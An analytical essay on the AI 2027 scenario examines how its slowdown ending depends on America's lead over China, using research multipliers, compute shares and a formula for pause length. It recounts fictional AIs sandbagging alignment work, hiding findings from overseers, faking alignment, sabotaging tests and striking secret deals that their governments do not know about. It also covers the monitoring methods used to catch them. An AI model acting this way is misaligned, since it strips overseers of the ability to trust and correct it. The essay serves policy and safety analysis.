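# How the AI 2027 slowdown ending depends on America's lead over China

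## The scenario, its two endings and what a lead means

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how companies might develop artificial intelligence that surpasses people at every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on April 3, 2025. Near the end, an American company finds signs that its most advanced AI is working against it, while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee must choose between pressing on and slowing down, and the scenario has an ending for each choice. If the committee presses on, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it slows down, things turn out well, but the company uses up its whole lead over China and needs most of America's AI chips to regain it. How far the better ending can guide real decisions therefore depends on how long America's lead is and how long it would take to make such an AI safe.

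### Who wrote it, and how firmly they believed it

The scenario has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, made the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) worked forward from the present, asking at each step what would happen next, and many times threw out the result and started over. They drew on feedback from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments.

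Their stated goal was accuracy, but a story needs details that nobody can forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team tried to choose the most likely course on the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, and filled in the rest with details they knew were individually unlikely. He put the odds of an AI having the particular goals described in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

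The title has misled many readers about the date. At publication, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually everything. Their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they raised to about 75% in July. In November, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that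 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### The story up to the vote

AI 2027 uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is the leading American AI company, three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. DeepCent is the leading Chinese one and stands in for companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, largely because it is short of chips, and the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research around DeepCent.

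OpenBrain's plan is to build AI that is good at AI research and to use it to build the next AI sooner. The authors express the effect as a single number, the AI R&D progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, define it by imagining two versions of the leading project. One uses AI in its research as normal. The other has to improve its algorithms without help from any AI made after 2024. If the second version needs N weeks to make the progress that the first makes in one, the multiplier is N. At 10x, then, one month of work yields ten months' worth of progress. OpenBrain's multiplier climbs steeply:

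| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier | Progress in algorithms per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | 1.5 months' worth |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | 3 months' worth |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x | 4 months' worth |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10x | 10 months' worth |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50x | just over 4 years' worth |

The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so it is much smaller than the speedup of any one task. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI that makes coding about 100 times as fast would make research as a whole only about five times as fast. The multiplier also leaves out compute, the computing power of AI chips. Better algorithms account for roughly half of AI progress and additional compute for the other half. AI researchers do not accelerate the growth of compute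 in the story, so a multiplier of 10x speeds up overall progress by only about 5x. (Lifland and colleagues estimated in November 2026, from a report by the evaluator METR on the AI company Anthropic, that AI was already speeding up overall progress by 1.7x, five months ahead of the scenario.) Nor does the multiplier measure how much progress is possible. If human researchers would reach the limits of what algorithms can do after five to ten years, a lab at 100x would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

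In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, which gives China its own copy. By August, China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, with a research speed multiplier of 10x compared with OpenBrain's 25x.

Meanwhile, in the story, the way OpenBrain trains its AIs makes them misaligned, meaning that they have goals their developers didn't intend. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. Some rewards honesty, but the company can tell an honest answer from a plausible one only where it can check the facts. Elsewhere, an AI that merely seems honest scores just as well. Agent-3 ends up trying to look good to its developers without plotting against them, but Agent-4 does plot against them and intends to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. People cannot simply read Agent-4's thoughts,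 because the company's AIs since Agent-3 have reasoned in long lists of numbers instead of English.

OpenBrain's researchers have suggestive but inconclusive evidence against Agent-4. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks (alignment is the work of giving an AI the intended goals), as if Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect a good deal of thinking about deception and takeover, but such probes often raise false alarms. The safety team wants to take Agent-4 out of use. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government tightens its control over the company, and in October 2027 an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The concerned researchers warn the committee that further reliance on it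 could end in an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the case is unproven and that a slowdown would give up America's lead.

### The two endings

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and gets a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 gradually wins the trust of the American government and military. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, then arrange a peace deal that suits themselves. In 2030 the AI created under the deal kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

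In the slowdown ending, the committee votes narrowly for caution, and OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and replaces it with Safer-1, a weaker AI that reasons in readable English. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, but regains it after the government gives it access to the chips of rival American companies. Its later AIs are aligned and stronger than China's AI, which is misaligned. The two countries reach a deal that leaves humans in control, and the committee holds a lot of power.

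Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that this second ending is not a recommendation. They wrote the race ending first, as the course they found most plausible, and then asked what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. They reject many of the choices people make in both endings, but they think slowing down is the better choice at the branch.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that the team spent some time trying to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were too short to solve alignment. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because the geopolitical assumptions it required were too hard to believe. The happy ending they published therefore assumes that alignment can be solved in the few months that the lead allows. Even in that ending, Lifland said, all the authors would agree that OpenBrain cannot be very confident that its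 new AI is safe.

### Months, points and chips

The two-month lead that concerns the committee means that the leading lab had its follower's current capabilities two months ago. The research group Epoch AI estimates such leads with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI had released o3, which scored 146.8, seven and a half months earlier, so on this comparison DeepSeek's model was at least that far behind. The comparison is imprecise because Epoch's margins of error for the two scores overlap.

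People also describe a lead as a difference in scores. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about two weeks old and had a score of 154.0, which put the Chinese model nine points behind. No fixed rate converts points into months. A nine-point gap is three months if the best score rises by three points a month, and nine months if it rises by one. Score gaps can also shrink even if the trailing developer is not catching up. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, a model from half a year ago may score within a point or two of the newest. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, which Caixin Global, in *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), summed up as near parity. Near parity in time, meaning a lead of a few weeks or less, is a stronger claim that a 2.7% score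 gap does not establish.

A third way to measure the lead is the ratio of American to Chinese compute. In August 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, all American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. America's advantage is therefore two to one if only OpenBrain's chips count and seven to one if every American chip counts, although in practice nobody could bring all of those chips into one project. The ratio is a better guide to who will improve faster than to whose AI is better today, because labs need chips both to run experiments and to run the AIs that do the research. A shortage of compute is the main reason DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace that August. A lead in compute can exist without a lead in time, as it does partway through the slowdown ending, when OpenBrain has far more chips than DeepCent but is no longer ahead in time.

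### Released and internal models

Estimates like Epoch AI's compare models that outsiders can use. A lab may also have unreleased models that its own staff use, and the lead in these internal models can be longer or shorter than the lead in released ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was competitive with o1, a model OpenAI had released in December 2024. Going by release dates, DeepSeek was about a month behind, but Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the true gap was wider. They reasoned that OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months, so it presumably had an earlier version about as good as R1 a few months before o1's release.

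The correction is simple arithmetic for anyone who knows how long each lab holds its models back:

lead in internal models = lead in released models + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay before release

If two labs release comparable models one month apart, but the leader kept its model in-house for four months before release and the follower kept its own for one, the leader's internal lead is four months. If the follower keeps its models in-house longer than the leader does, the internal lead is smaller than the public one, and the race can be close even when the public lead looks comfortable. Labs seldom disclose these delays, which makes the internal lead hard to estimate.

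In the scenario, anyone who judged the labs by their public products would underrate both OpenBrain and DeepCent. In June 2027 the best OpenBrain models available to the public are versions of Agent-1, while the company itself runs hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3, which is two generations ahead. DeepCent has a stolen copy of Agent-2, which OpenBrain never put on sale. The internal lead is what matters for a decision about slowing down, because labs do their research with their internal models.

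In 2025 the authors already believed that the public was months behind what the labs had in-house, and they listed the growth of this gap among the main lessons of AI 2027. The multiplier explains why they expected the gap to grow even if the delay stays the same. A three-month delay amounts to three months of algorithmic progress without help from AI, but to two and a half years' worth at a multiplier of 10x.

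## How the slowdown ending loses the lead and wins it back

OpenBrain is two months ahead of China's DeepCent when the committee votes in October 2027. It loses that lead by December and has a small one again by February 2028. The table tracks the lead from mid-2026 onward. A dash means *AI 2027* gives no figure.

| Date | OpenBrain's lead | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's share of world compute | DeepCent's share |
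|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Six months | – | – | – | About 6% |
| February 2027 | – | 3x (Agent-2) | – | Twice DeepCent's | – |
| August 2027 | Two months | 25x | 10x | 20% | 10% |
| October 2027, at the vote | Two months | 70x (Agent-4) | – | 20% | 10% |
| October 2027, after the vote | Shrinking | 20x (Safer-1) | – | 20% | 10% |
| November 2027 | Shrinking | – | – | 50% | 10% |
| December 2027 | None | – | – | 50% | 10% |
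| January 2028 | – | About 70x (Safer-2) | – | 50% | 10% |
| February 2028 | Small, growing slowly | 200x (Safer-3) | 150x | 50% | 10% |

The 6% for mid-2026 combines two figures from AI 2027. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and the group of companies led by DeepCent uses nearly half of that. The multiplier for January 2028 is an inference from a footnote in AI 2027 that puts Safer-2 roughly level with the October version of Agent-4.

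### From six months to two

China gets its 12% of the world's AI compute by smuggling banned Taiwanese chips, buying older ones and making its own, which are about three years behind the best. DeepCent does impressive work with what it has, but it is falling behind in algorithms because its AIs are weaker than OpenBrain's and help its researchers less.

The theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 makes up for much of this. At the time, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research. DeepCent's chips are of many different kinds and hard to run together, but within about a month Agent-2 has helped it use them almost as efficiently as American companies use theirs. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little immediate damage. China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to a heavily guarded site and closed that site's outside connections.

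Smaller leaks continue through the summer as a spy at OpenBrain keeps passing secrets to Beijing. Before the Americans catch him in August 2027, China learns how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. Without the spying, America's two-month lead that August would presumably have been longer.

The multipliers fit a lead of that length, since DeepCent's AIs in August speed up research about as much as OpenBrain's did in June.

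From August on, China can no longer rely on stolen models and has to train its own. The United States has also tightened its restrictions on chip exports, so AI 2027 predicts that the gap will, if anything, grow. It does grow in the race ending, where DeepCent is three months behind by November. The lead in the slowdown ending would have been roughly the same if OpenBrain had not slowed down.

American officials regard even small leads as decisive. Some of them wonder whether a six-month lead in AI would be enough to leave an opponent defenseless in cyberwarfare. In August they draw up two plans in case China threatens the lead, one to give OpenBrain the data centers of its American rivals and one to attack Chinese data centers militarily. China, which fears losing the race, tries to open arms control talks, but the effort fails because American officials would rather widen their lead than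 negotiate.

### What shutting down Agent-4 costs

In the bad ending, the committee votes 6–4 to use Agent-4. In the good ending, two members vote the other way, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down.

After the vote, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running for now but locks the shared memory through which its half a million copies communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. Weaker AIs can read those messages, and the alignment team uses the lies it finds there to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers. Only about ten people on the secret project had relevant experience before, so the newcomers multiply its expertise by five.

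The enlarged team then interrogates copies of Agent-4 saved at weekly intervals. It isolates the copies and asks each one the same questions about Agent-4's earlier research. They all claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand, but they contradict one another under detailed follow-up questions. The team concludes that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read the inner workings of neural networks and has kept this secret because it wants to use the knowledge to make its successor loyal to itself. Only this evidence persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

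Its replacement, Safer-1, starts from the same basic training as Agent-2, which DeepCent has had a copy of since February. OpenBrain removes the features that let later models reason in numbers, makes Safer-1 think in English and avoids training those thoughts to look nice. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because the rest of its training is much the same as Agent-4's, but people can read its plans and notice any plot. According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because research has become too fast for people to keep up with unaided and the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control.

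Agent-4 speeds up research 70x, so a month of work with it yields nearly six years' worth of progress in algorithms. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20x, a little less than the AI that OpenBrain was using in August.

This suggests that OpenBrain loses its lead sooner than AI 2027 says. In October, a DeepCent that is two months behind should have about what OpenBrain had in August, including a multiplier near 25x. If so, the best AI that OpenBrain is willing to use is no better than DeepCent's from the moment Safer-1 takes over. Yet AI 2027 describes the gap in November as still narrowing. That description may account for what OpenBrain has learned from Agent-4, or for the quick gains expected from training Safer-1 further. AI 2027 gives no multiplier for DeepCent between August and February, so we can't determine the exact week when OpenBrain loses its lead.

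### The other companies' chips

In November the government carries out the first of its August plans to protect what remains of OpenBrain's lead. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets him direct private industry for national defense. He effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

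American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute, but OpenBrain cannot get all of it. According to a footnote in AI 2027, the remaining 20% sits in small clusters, runs critical services, or is too hard to gather and secure. The takeover goes quickly because the rival companies' leaders agree to it, file no lawsuits and accept token payments. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain, under a new leadership that they share with government officials. They agree partly to keep some power and partly because they trust OpenBrain's safety record much less than OpenBrain does. AI 2027 says the plan would be a huge political and legal nightmare if they resisted.

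OpenBrain can more than double its compute this way because American chips are widely spread beforehand. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, projects that each of the two or three largest AI companies will have 15–20% of the world's AI compute. It also projects that the world total will reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by December 2027. On those figures, the consolidation moves the equivalent of about 30 million H100s to OpenBrain, three times as many as DeepCent has.

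### Level with China in December

The consolidation does not save the lead. By December the two companies have AIs of similar capability. AI 2027 attributes the loss of the lead to OpenBrain's decision to go back and work on alignment, and says in a footnote that the company "burned their lead" by spending a few months on a more transparent AI. The good ending therefore includes the parity that opponents of a slowdown warned about in October.

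OpenBrain does have five times DeepCent's compute. The authors argue that this counts for more than it used to. In the past, talented researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips, as DeepSeek did with its V3 model, but by December 2027 AIs do all the AI research in both countries. (Whether more chips really could restore a lost lead is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

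Neither company can easily steal from or cripple the other, because both now have security designed to withstand the intelligence services of a major power. AI 2027 calls this a deadlock. DeepCent still suffers more from it. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25%, much of it because of precautions such as testing a data set many times over in case the Americans have tampered with it. Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain less, partly because it has more compute. DeepCent improved its security quickly by bringing everything together in one place, but a single failure there could now do great harm, so its staff work more cautiously.

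China fears that America's advantage in compute will soon give it a lead that China can never overcome. It wants both countries to slow down, and it considers going to war if America refuses. It was already preparing to invade Taiwan, where most of America's AI chips are made. Diplomats discuss war, a pause in AI development, a joint research project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think the two countries could verify an agreement, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to be seen as giving in. The two governments reach no agreement. America tightens its export controls again and requires AI chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that track their location.

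China wants a deal at every point, including in August, when it is two months behind, and in the November of the race ending, when it is three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions. America turns down the November offer because it is winning. There is still no deal in December of the slowdown ending, after America has lost its lead. Losing the lead does not make the American government more willing to compromise, at least while it has a large advantage in chips.

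### Ahead again, but short of time

Over the next month, hundreds of alignment researchers join OpenBrain and use Safer-1 to develop Safer-2. They try one training method after another, compare what each was meant to teach with what the resulting AI actually thinks, and discard many misaligned models. Safer-2, ready in January 2028, is transparent and aligned, and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. OpenBrain has taken about three months to get back to that level with an AI it can trust.

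DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned in the same way. But it cannot slow down without "falling further behind", a phrase that implies OpenBrain is already ahead again by January. DeepCent needs an alignment method that works quickly and barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, but DeepCent has fewer people who could judge those claims than OpenBrain had in August. The Chinese government orders the company to pick a method, which AI 2027 calls wishful thinking, and the chosen method does not work.

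In February 2028 OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200x, against 150x for DeepCent-1. OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent, but its research is only a third faster by this measure. AI 2027 describes such figures as highly uncertain. At this speed, the compute needed for experiments is the main limit on research, and AI 2027 assumes that a multiplier much above 25x is possible only if AIs choose experiments better than the best human researchers do.

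American cyberattacks now slow China's progress by 40%, a figure that includes the time China spends defending itself. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether DeepCent's 150x already includes this slowdown. If not, DeepCent is advancing at about 90x, less than half of OpenBrain's speed, and the new lead should grow faster than the two stated multipliers suggest.

After America regains its advantage, the president chooses to race ahead rather than proceed more carefully. Safer-3, asked for advice, had set out three strategies: America could hold its AI back and let China overtake it, race ahead until it can crush China, or make a deal. A deal would lower the risk of war and leave more time to deal with dangers that even Safer-3 cannot foresee in its successors. Both countries set up special economic zones to build a robot economy quickly. Most of the new robots are for factories and construction sites,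 but many are for war, and China makes vague threats, including of nuclear war.

By April OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any human in every field. Almost a million AIs do research at 40 times human speed, and the human alignment researchers cannot follow their work. The test results look good, but AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. If an earlier step went wrong, people would find out only when it was too late. Some human researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

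This refusal shows more about the value of a small lead than the October vote does. In October, the committee only narrowly agreed to give up two months of lead, even with warning signs, a leaked memo and a public outcry. In April nothing comparable has happened, and nobody in charge is willing to give up any of the lead. OpenBrain continues, and the story ends well because Safer-4 happens to be aligned, though people never get the time to make sure.

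Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent's next model, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned. At a summit in June, American diplomats offer to prove this if China hands over the model's weights. The Chinese government suspects a trick and refuses, but agrees to use its own older models to run tests that Safer-4 designed. The tests find nothing wrong. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests.

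In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits that it is misaligned and cares nothing for China, and offers to bargain. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to strength, so Safer-4 and the United States, the stronger side, get most of them and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In exchange for a few percent more, DeepCent-2 agrees to let America replace the Chinese government. To enforce the bargain, the two AIs design a third, Consensus-1, which both countries install on new chips under what looks to the public like an ordinary peace treaty. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its own government only about the treaty. The Chinese government falls in 2030, in a bloodless coup that AIs have been planning for years.

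The deal that ends the race is between the AIs, and the Chinese government does not know what it has agreed to. The deal's terms depend on how far ahead America is in July. If DeepCent-2 had been as strong as Safer-4, it could presumably have demanded about half.

### What has to go right

The authors describe this ending as their best guess at how people could muddle through with "a combination of luck, rude awakenings, pivots, intense technical alignment effort", and with virtuous people winning the struggles for power. As far as the lead is concerned, the ending depends on five conditions:

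- OpenBrain has a lead to lose. It needs about three months to replace Agent-4 with an aligned AI of equal ability, and its two-month lead covers most of that time.
- There is spare American compute. The government can more than double OpenBrain's share within weeks because other American companies have the chips, and because their leaders give them up without a fight.
- Neither side can steal from the other or stop its work. If DeepCent could copy Safer-2 as it copied Agent-2, it would share in whatever OpenBrain gained from its additional chips. The deadlock also has to favor America. A three-month delay would probably have put OpenBrain behind if its attacks had not been slowing DeepCent by a quarter.
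- Alignment succeeds quickly. The authors concede that the ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions, and a later section examines whether the schedule is believable. They estimate that hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI. If Safer-2 had arrived in April instead of January, OpenBrain would have had to choose between using a misaligned AI and falling well behind.
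- DeepCent cannot afford to pause. It suspects that its AI is misaligned but has a fifth of OpenBrain's compute, so it presses on and ends up with an AI that betrays it. An aligned DeepCent-2 would have bargained on China's behalf, and America would have had to offer the Chinese government a real compromise or go on racing.

The last condition is risky because, for most of 2028, a misaligned AI that is superhuman at everything advises the Chinese government and is part of its military. This AI bargains instead of fighting because America's Safer-4 is stronger, so humanity's safety in this ending depends on America being ahead by July.

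Some of these conditions also work against each other. The consolidation that gives OpenBrain its chips also frightens China into considering war. The secrecy that protects OpenBrain's models makes it harder for the Americans to convince China that DeepCent-2 is dangerous.

### The authors' later figure of three to six months

*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's later reply to readers who thought its scenario underrated China, gives a different account of the lead. In this account, China lags by three to six months through 2028 and never fully closes the gap.

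That description fits the race ending fairly well. DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026 and three months behind in November 2027, although it comes within two months in between. The description does not fit the slowdown ending, in which the lead is two months at the vote and gone by December, and DeepCent is still close behind the following April. It may have been meant only for the race ending, or it may have been written from memory. For the slowdown ending, the scenario's dated figures are more reliable.

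The reasoning in *Why America Wins* is still useful because it shows why America's lead might be only three to six months despite a five-to-one advantage in chips. The paper estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. But companies do the research, and America's chips are spread among many of them. Google, probably the largest owner, had about 15% of the world total and OpenAI 5–10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. The paper assumes that by 2027 China will bring 10% of the world's compute together in one national project and the leading American company will have 15–20%, at most twice as much. The AI Futures Project adds that China could catch up or even take the lead if it concentrates its chips better than America does.

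The difference between the two accounts matters a great deal for a decision to slow down. OpenBrain's detour from Agent-4 to Safer-2 takes about three months. On a simple count, a company with a six-month lead could make the same detour and still be three months ahead, without taking over anyone's chips. A company with a three-month lead would end up about even with its rival. OpenBrain's lead is only two months, so its recovery depends on everything else going right.

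## How long a pause a given lead buys

A lab that stops improving its AI stays ahead until its follower reaches the level at which it stopped. *AI 2027* has no formula for how long that takes. The one below is simple arithmetic, not a published result:

T = D × (vL / vT)

D is the lead, measured in time, and T is how long the leader can pause before the follower catches up. vL and vT are the average speeds of the leader and the follower over the stretch that separates the two labs. The leader crossed that stretch in time D, so its length is D × vL, and the follower needs T = D × vL / vT to cross it. If the leader is six months ahead and the follower moves half as fast, the leader can pause for twelve months.

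| Lead when the leader stops | Follower equally fast | Follower two-thirds as fast | Follower half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Six months | Nine months | Twelve months |
| Two months | Two months | Three months | Four months |
| Two weeks | Two weeks | Three weeks | Four weeks |

By the same arithmetic, a pause of length P that ends before the follower catches up uses up P × (vT / vL) of the lead. In November 2026, Abu Baker (2026) argued in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that American labs could slow down for a month or so without risking their lead over China. The arithmetic supports this if the lead is six months. A month's standstill would use up one month of that lead at equal speeds, or two weeks if China moves half as fast. If the lead is only two weeks, the same standstill would leave America two weeks behind at equal speeds.

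A lead is usually measured by how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. During a pause, this measure doesn't show that the follower is catching up. Suppose the leader stops with a six-month lead and the follower keeps up its old pace. Three months later, the follower has what the leader had three months before it stopped, which is still six months ago. The measured lead stays at six months until the follower draws level, even though the capability gap shrinks the whole time. A government that wanted to know how much of its pause remained would have to track that gap instead.

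### Which speeds to compare

The formula compares how fast the two labs move at the same level of capability, not on the same date. The difference matters once AI does much of the research. In August 2027 of the scenario, DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace because it has fewer chips and weaker AI. Once DeepCent reaches the level OpenBrain had in August, its AI should be about as useful for research as OpenBrain's was then, leaving only the shortage of chips to slow it down. A two-month lead would therefore probably allow a pause shorter than the four months that the August speeds suggest.

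The race ending, in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down, gives a rough estimate of how much the chips matter. DeepCent is two months behind in August and three months behind in November, so in those three months it goes from OpenBrain's June level to its August level. OpenBrain made the same progress in two months. DeepCent is therefore about two-thirds as fast, and would take about three months to close a two-month lead if OpenBrain paused. Both leads are round numbers, so the true ratio could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

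*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes the same kind of estimate for real labs. Avi Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because research is hard to split into parts that can run at the same time. If the American lab's research is 1.9 times as fast, a six-month lead allows a pause of a little over eleven months, and a two-month lead allows a little under four.

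Parrack's two figures fit a rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute. OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute at the October vote, so the rule would make it about 1.4 times as fast. The race ending implies 1.5 times, which is close to that estimate.

### What rolling back costs

The formula assumes that the leader keeps using its best AI. OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 and goes back to something weaker, which uses up lead immediately. If R is how long ago the leader had an AI as capable as the one it goes back to, the formula becomes:

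T = (D − R) × (vL / vT)

If R is larger than D, the leader is behind from the first day.

Safer-1 speeds up research 20x. OpenBrain's research multiplier was 10x in June and 25x in August, so it must have passed 20x around the end of July, about two and a half months before the vote. DeepCent is only two months behind, so replacing Agent-4 with Safer-1 immediately puts OpenBrain about two weeks behind DeepCent in the AI each company uses. A lab with a six-month lead could roll back just as far and still be three and a half months ahead.

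However, OpenBrain presumably still has Agent-4's weights and could switch it back on in an emergency. If Agent-4 counts toward its lead, OpenBrain stays ahead until DeepCent has an equally good AI. DeepCent reaches that point in December if it is as fast as OpenBrain, in January if it is two-thirds as fast, and in February if it is half as fast.

In the scenario, the two companies are using AIs of similar capability by December. The half-speed date doesn't fit this, because it would give DeepCent an AI with Agent-4's 70x multiplier in February, when DeepCent's multiplier in the scenario is already 150x. The two-thirds-speed date fits well. DeepCent would reach Agent-4's level in January, the same month that OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is about as good as Agent-4 was. Rough parity around the turn of the year is therefore believable.

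If DeepCent is two-thirds as fast as OpenBrain, the three-month detour from Agent-4 to Safer-2 uses up OpenBrain's entire two-month lead.

### Why two months can be a large gap

In mid-2026 of the scenario, OpenBrain is six months ahead and AI speeds up its research about 1.5x, so its lead amounts to nine months' worth of algorithmic progress without AI's help. At the vote in October 2027, OpenBrain is only two months ahead, but AI sped up its research 25x in August and 50x in September, so its lead amounts to 75 months' worth, or more than six years. Although the lead in calendar time has fallen by two-thirds, the gap in algorithms has grown about eightfold.

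This is why China's leaders in the scenario, like American officials, conclude that small differences in AI capabilities will soon become critical gaps in military capability.

A larger gap in capability does not allow a longer pause. DeepCent can make up six years' worth of progress in two or three months, because at each step it has AI about as good as OpenBrain had at that step. Acceleration makes a two-month lead far more powerful but doesn't make it last much longer.

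If nobody pauses, the same ratio of speeds determines whether the lead grows. A follower that is as fast as the leader at every level of capability stays two months behind, even as the gap in capability widens. One that is two-thirds as fast falls about ten days further behind each month. Parrack's estimate for real labs is closer to half speed, so China would fall about two weeks further behind each month if it got no help from American models or secrets. Few such estimates have been published, and his is preliminary.

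The leader can also stall because it reaches the limit of its current approach. In September 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is close to exhausting what Agent-4's kind of AI can achieve. When a lab stalls this way, its follower catches up until one of them finds a new approach.

All these figures depend on how suddenly progress accelerates. AI 2027 says the developments it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, OpenBrain's two-month lead at the vote would contain 15 months' worth of progress instead of 75.

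### Partial pauses and other complications

Few real pauses stop all AI research. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of its training, by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group suspects this estimate is slightly low. Because other research continues during the delay, a six-week pause in pretraining uses up far less than six weeks of lead.

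A waiting period, during which a lab may not use a new model to develop the next one, can delay AI progress by more than its own length because each new model has to wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. The AI Futures Project expects that keeping it throughout the acceleration would delay Anthropic's full automation of AI research by about two weeks and its automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that this would cause delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively, assuming that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. If China didn't pause and otherwise progressed as fast as America, this rule would use up a two-month lead by the time AI did all AI research, and most of a six-month lead by the time it could do nearly all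 white-collar work.

OpenBrain's nearest competitor may be another American company rather than China. In July 2027, its American rivals release AIs nearly as good as the automated programmer OpenBrain had in January. If OpenBrain paused alone for long enough, one of them would overtake it, and the pause would no longer keep more dangerous AI from being built. Abu Baker therefore wants Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to slow down together.

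The formula also treats capability as a single quantity and speed as fixed. A follower could match the leader at programming and still be far behind at running experiments. China might respond to an American pause by pooling its chips, or it might slow down too, as it wants to do in the scenario. And two countries with equally good AI might not be equally powerful. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy of accepting weaker models but putting them into robots, drones and missile targeting systems while America's better AI is still answering questions in a data center.

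The most important omission is copying.

### What a follower can copy

Copying speeds up the follower's progress, but only toward capabilities the leader already has.

Stealing the weights of the leader's best model closes the gap almost at once. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 takes under two hours. Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers, so that the traffic doesn't stand out. DeepCent then has to get the model running well on its own chips, but it doesn't have to invent or train it. Parrack calls America's lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take most of it overnight. He doesn't think the leading labs are on course to protect themselves against a foreign government.

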